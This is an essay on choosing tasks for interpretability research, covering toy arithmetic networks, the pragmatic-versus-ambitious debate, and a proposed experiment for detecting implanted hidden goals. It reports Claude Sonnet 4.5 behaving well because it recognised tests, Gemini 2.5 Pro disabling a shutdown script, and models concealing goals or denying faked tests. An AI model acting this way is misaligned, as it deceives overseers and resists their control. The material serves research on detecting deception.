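Known answers are also more useful for rejecting an interpretability method than for approving one. Researchers have good reason to distrust a method that wrongly explains a network whose workings are clear, but a method that explains the network correctly may still fail on story prompts that differ in length or have several reasonable answers.

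### Fruit flies and small networks

Biologists learned much of what they know about heredity from fruit flies and bacteria, which are simple and breed quickly. By analogy, researchers could study a network that only adds to learn about networks that do much more. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability is trying to be "the biology of AI", because training, like evolution, produces complicated structures that nobody designed.

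In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts also points out that the greater difficulty of studying living things has not discouraged biologists.

Findings from fruit flies apply to people partly because the two species share ancestors and many genes. Neural networks don't share ancestors, although they often share an architecture and a training method. The analogy therefore depends on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits.

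The evidence that findings from small networks carry over to pretrained language models is mixed. Both use periodic codes for numbers, but they organise deduction differently. Small networks are therefore a good source of hypotheses about large ones, but researchers have to test each hypothesis again in the large models.

In AI safety, "model organism" usually means a model that researchers have trained to have a harmful trait, such as a secret goal, so that they can study it. They build these models to resemble a particular danger, unlike fruit flies and addition networks, which they choose for their simplicity.

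### Searching under the streetlight

Critics say researchers favour tasks with tidy inputs and exact answers because these are easier to study, even though what they want to understand lies elsewhere. The concern extends beyond arithmetic. In *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked readers to suggest behaviours of GPT-2 small for its team to explain. Its own examples included completing a sentence with the right name and turning "Big Government Agency" into "BGA".

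The choice of task can bias conclusions as well as narrow them. If researchers keep only the tasks on which they find a neat circuit, the published circuits will make neural networks look neater than they are. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2023 when he criticised researchers for not explaining how they chose the small tasks they studied.

Defenders of studying arithmetic can reply that researchers who study sums like 44 + 22 are usually hoping to develop methods that might later work on tasks that are harder to study. This is a reasonable defence of testing a new technique on arithmetic first, but it doesn't justify a general claim about reasoning. The features that make sums convenient to study, such as operands in fixed places, also affect the mechanism a model uses to solve them.

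Interpretability techniques can also be too closely fitted to clean tasks. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A model that writes out its reasoning chooses each token partly at random, so researchers can't trace a gradient from the final answer back through those choices. Patching and similar methods have worked on logic, planning and beliefs, but mostly after researchers simplified the tasks to have short answers.

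### Whether solved toy problems help engineers

Casper also argued that research on toy problems avoids the hardest part of interpretability, which is coming up with the right hypothesis. People can write a short program for addition, so they can easily guess what an addition network might be doing. But people use neural networks for problems they can't program by hand. When an advanced system fails, the cause is unlikely to be so simple. Casper concluded that researchers should try to automate the search for hypotheses and judge their tools by what engineers can do with them.

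One commenter replied that many toy problems in science have led to theories that helped with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper found this plausible but vague. He answered that work on toy problems should eventually produce competitive engineering tools, and that he had seen no clear trend towards this in six years of research on circuits.

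His point about easy hypotheses is weaker than it looks, because a short program for a task specifies what the network has to achieve, but the network may achieve it in a way that no programmer would choose. Modular addition is easy to program, yet Nanda did not expect the network to use trigonometry. ARC's researchers can solve the second-largest-number task by hand and still don't understand a network that has learned it.

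The claim about theories has some support too. Nanda recommended a four-step strategy for using toy models: reproduce a puzzling phenomenon in the smallest network that shows it, work out how that network operates, extract the general lesson, and test it elsewhere. The strategy worked in his own study of grokking.

Language models use periodic representations in ordinary addition and in calendar questions. Nanda's guess that none of the trigonometry would carry over to other problems, because "modular addition is weird", was therefore too pessimistic for tasks that involve addition. It still looks right for tasks about made-up creatures and false beliefs.

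Evidence of practical benefits mostly comes from outside arithmetic. Potts cites the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), which led to better versions of another type of language model. He also points to number theory, which people considered useless until it became the basis of modern encryption. That example shows that an obscure subject can become important, but not how often this happens, because nobody lists the subjects that stayed obscure.

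Potts therefore wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, and objects to choosing only toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the methods. He wrote in August 2025 that he could not yet point to a success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, for instance, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and system prompt. Circuit analysis played no publicly known part. Potts also recommends more deep theory and less dependence on AI safety as a justification, so he isn't arguing for applied work alone.

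### The pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team soon had an example of a safety success from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests and found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

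*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case to argue for a new way of choosing projects. A team should first identify a "North Star", a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Since those models don't exist yet, the team then needs a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that indicates progress towards the goal, such as suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

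The proxy can also mislead researchers. Subtracting those activations might have made Sonnet behave badly by interfering with concepts related to misalignment, even if the model would never have behaved that way in real use. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it. Similarly, a lie detector that only catches statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but still miss real deception.

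The team had learned the value of proxy tasks from its own work on sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into many directions. In the first half of 2024, it measured how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations with only a few directions active. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much from this. The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders for specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

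The new approach also favours simple methods. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, with no need to examine its activations, and found that it was confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or allow the shutdown. It always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first.

In earlier advice, Nanda ranked algorithmic tasks below several other areas of interpretability, but such tasks still serve as practice. For example, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* regularly sets challenges in which readers work out how a small network counts the distinct symbols in a list.

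Nanda's advice has changed more on what researchers should do after practising. He used to recommend building a toy network to study a confusing phenomenon. His team now recommends starting with a current model that shows the phenomenon, exploring for about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. The team no longer considers toy networks, GPT-2 small or models with deliberately implanted traits generally useful settings, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Projects in these settings can still be worthwhile, but they need a more convincing ultimate goal and a more convincing task for measuring progress towards it.

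The team argues that more researchers should move towards pragmatic work, but it doesn't want everyone to abandon complete explanation, which it calls one bet among several. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people already do pragmatic work.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) in a personal capacity. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer a little information with each printout and can easily mislead them. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks a full explanation could do the same when two hypotheses predict identical behaviour, as they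 might if a model were scheming.

He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. The DeepMind team, by contrast, expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, particularly if they arrive soon, so it considers current models a good guide.

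Gao argues that ambitious research does provide feedback, because researchers can measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, then make the test stricter. He reports that his team has explained behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas an earlier circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity used more than two dozen whole attention heads. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to have sparse connections instead of explaining existing ones. He hopes that a fully explained GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that help researchers build an explainable GPT-2.

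One commenter objected that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains so much detail about the world. A person might instead look up only the details relevant to one question, but would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter asked how Gao's goal differs from pragmatic interpretability if he would accept less than this.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, hopes to avoid the limits of human understanding by having computers search for the explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he points out that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but can't predict the rate by analysing the model. ARC wants to make such predictions possible, and then use explanations to predict when a model will stop behaving well. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about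 a 10% chance of success before broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

Others object to how pragmatic researchers choose problems. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a practical justification in advance discourages important science. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the use of downstream safety metrics to judge interpretability. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability commented on the Alignment Forum copy of the post that the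 field's disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while forcing it to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistant would learn from large amounts of ordinary text, so researchers would not have to choose one kind of reasoning at the start. They would still need to choose tasks on which to check its answers.

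None of these replies is a reason to study arithmetic in particular. Gao and Christiano want complete explanations, and a simple domain is useful to them mainly because it makes such explanations easier to reach. Someone who agrees with them could study logic or list-sorting just as well.

### Criteria for choosing a domain

The arguments suggest five criteria for comparing possible tasks:

- Ground truth: researchers can tell whether the model's answer is right and, ideally, can check an explanation of how the model reached it.
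- Control over inputs: they can change one relevant detail and leave everything else alone.
- Competence: the model performs the task reliably, including on versions that defeat shortcuts.
- Resemblance: the task makes the same demands as the behaviour that the researchers ultimately want to understand.
- A risky prediction: the explanation implies something about another task or model that could turn out to be false.

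| Criterion | Arithmetic | Logic | Planning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Exact answers and several candidate algorithms | Exact answers when the premises are explicit | Exact in puzzles, looser in poems | Clear in simple belief stories, disputed for emotions and norms |
| Control over inputs | Very good | Good, if the pair changes a premise and not just the question | Good in games, harder in text | Poor, because one change can make a story nonsensical |
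| Competence | High for small numbers | Uneven across rules and models | High in specialised game networks, mixed in open language models | Unreliable in many open models |
| What it resembles | Single calculations within a longer solution | Applying explicit rules | Choosing a step because of a later aim | Tracking what someone else knows |
| A risky prediction | Late MLPs also compute conclusions in logic | Heads that find a relevant rule also find a relevant fact in a story | Changing an internal goal also changes the steps before it in other tasks | Parts that handle outdated beliefs also handle outdated maps |

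The marks in such a table shouldn't be added up, because the criteria aren't equally important. Poor competence rules a task out whatever its other merits, since a model that can't do the task has no successful mechanism to explain. An explanation that predicts nothing outside its own task can't show that a finding carries over. The importance of the remaining criteria depends on the purpose. Testing a new version of patching requires ground truth and control, so it should probably begin with arithmetic. Resemblance matters more for studying how a model decides which facts are relevant, and a logic problem with several unused rules would suit that purpose better.

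### A first task for detecting hidden goals

Arithmetic is a poor first choice for a researcher who wants to detect hidden goals, meaning aims that a model pursues but conceals from the people who use or test it. Adding 44 and 22 involves no hidden goal, so even a complete explanation of how a model does it wouldn't show how a model pursues and conceals one.

Planning is closer to deception than arithmetic is, because a goal should influence the steps that lead to it, as the planned rhyme "rabbit" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the model had no reason to hide that plan. Belief tasks cover another part of deception, since a model that deceives someone may need to keep track of what that person knows, but they don't involve a secret goal either.

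A better first task is to study a model in which other researchers have secretly implanted a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this as a proxy task for identifying hidden goals, citing an earlier experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers, who did not know what it was, tried to find it. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, teams that used sparse autoencoders won.

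The task meets most of the criteria. The researchers who trained the model know its goal, although they don't know how the model represents it. They can control the inputs by writing situations in which the goal should or shouldn't affect the answer. They can also train a second model the same way but without the goal, which gives them something like a minimal pair of models. Before the search begins, they can check that the first model acts on its goal.

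It is less certain that a goal people implant through extra training resembles one that develops by accident. The two may look quite different inside a model. The DeepMind team also points out that the investigators in the earlier experiment had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. This would probably be much less useful against a real hidden goal.

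A fairly small experiment could avoid that flaw. One team trains a shopping assistant to favour an invented brand and to deny doing so. It trains a second assistant on similar material without the preference, then gives both to another team without the training data. The second team begins by questioning the assistants and reading their written reasoning. If that fails, it tries probes and sparse autoencoders. It has to name the favoured brand without wrongly attributing a hidden preference to the other assistant.

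If the team finds a direction in the activations that seems to represent the goal, suppressing it should remove the preference for the brand without making the assistant worse at comparing prices. If the direction only represents the brand's name, the assistant might stop mentioning the brand but still steer customers away from its competitors.

The risky prediction is that the method will work on other models. The team should settle on its method in advance and try it on a model that acquired a different goal through a different kind of training, such as rewards for certain answers instead of documents about a brand. If the method works only on the first assistant, it probably detects how that assistant was made. If it works on both, the next step is to look for concealment that nobody implanted, for example in models that deny having faked a software test. The DeepMind team suggests using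 such cases in research on deception, but warns that researchers would first need good evidence that the model was being deceptive.

Arithmetic might become useful if the method fails on the first assistant. The team could then try the method on a small addition network to find out whether it is faulty or the goal is harder to find.
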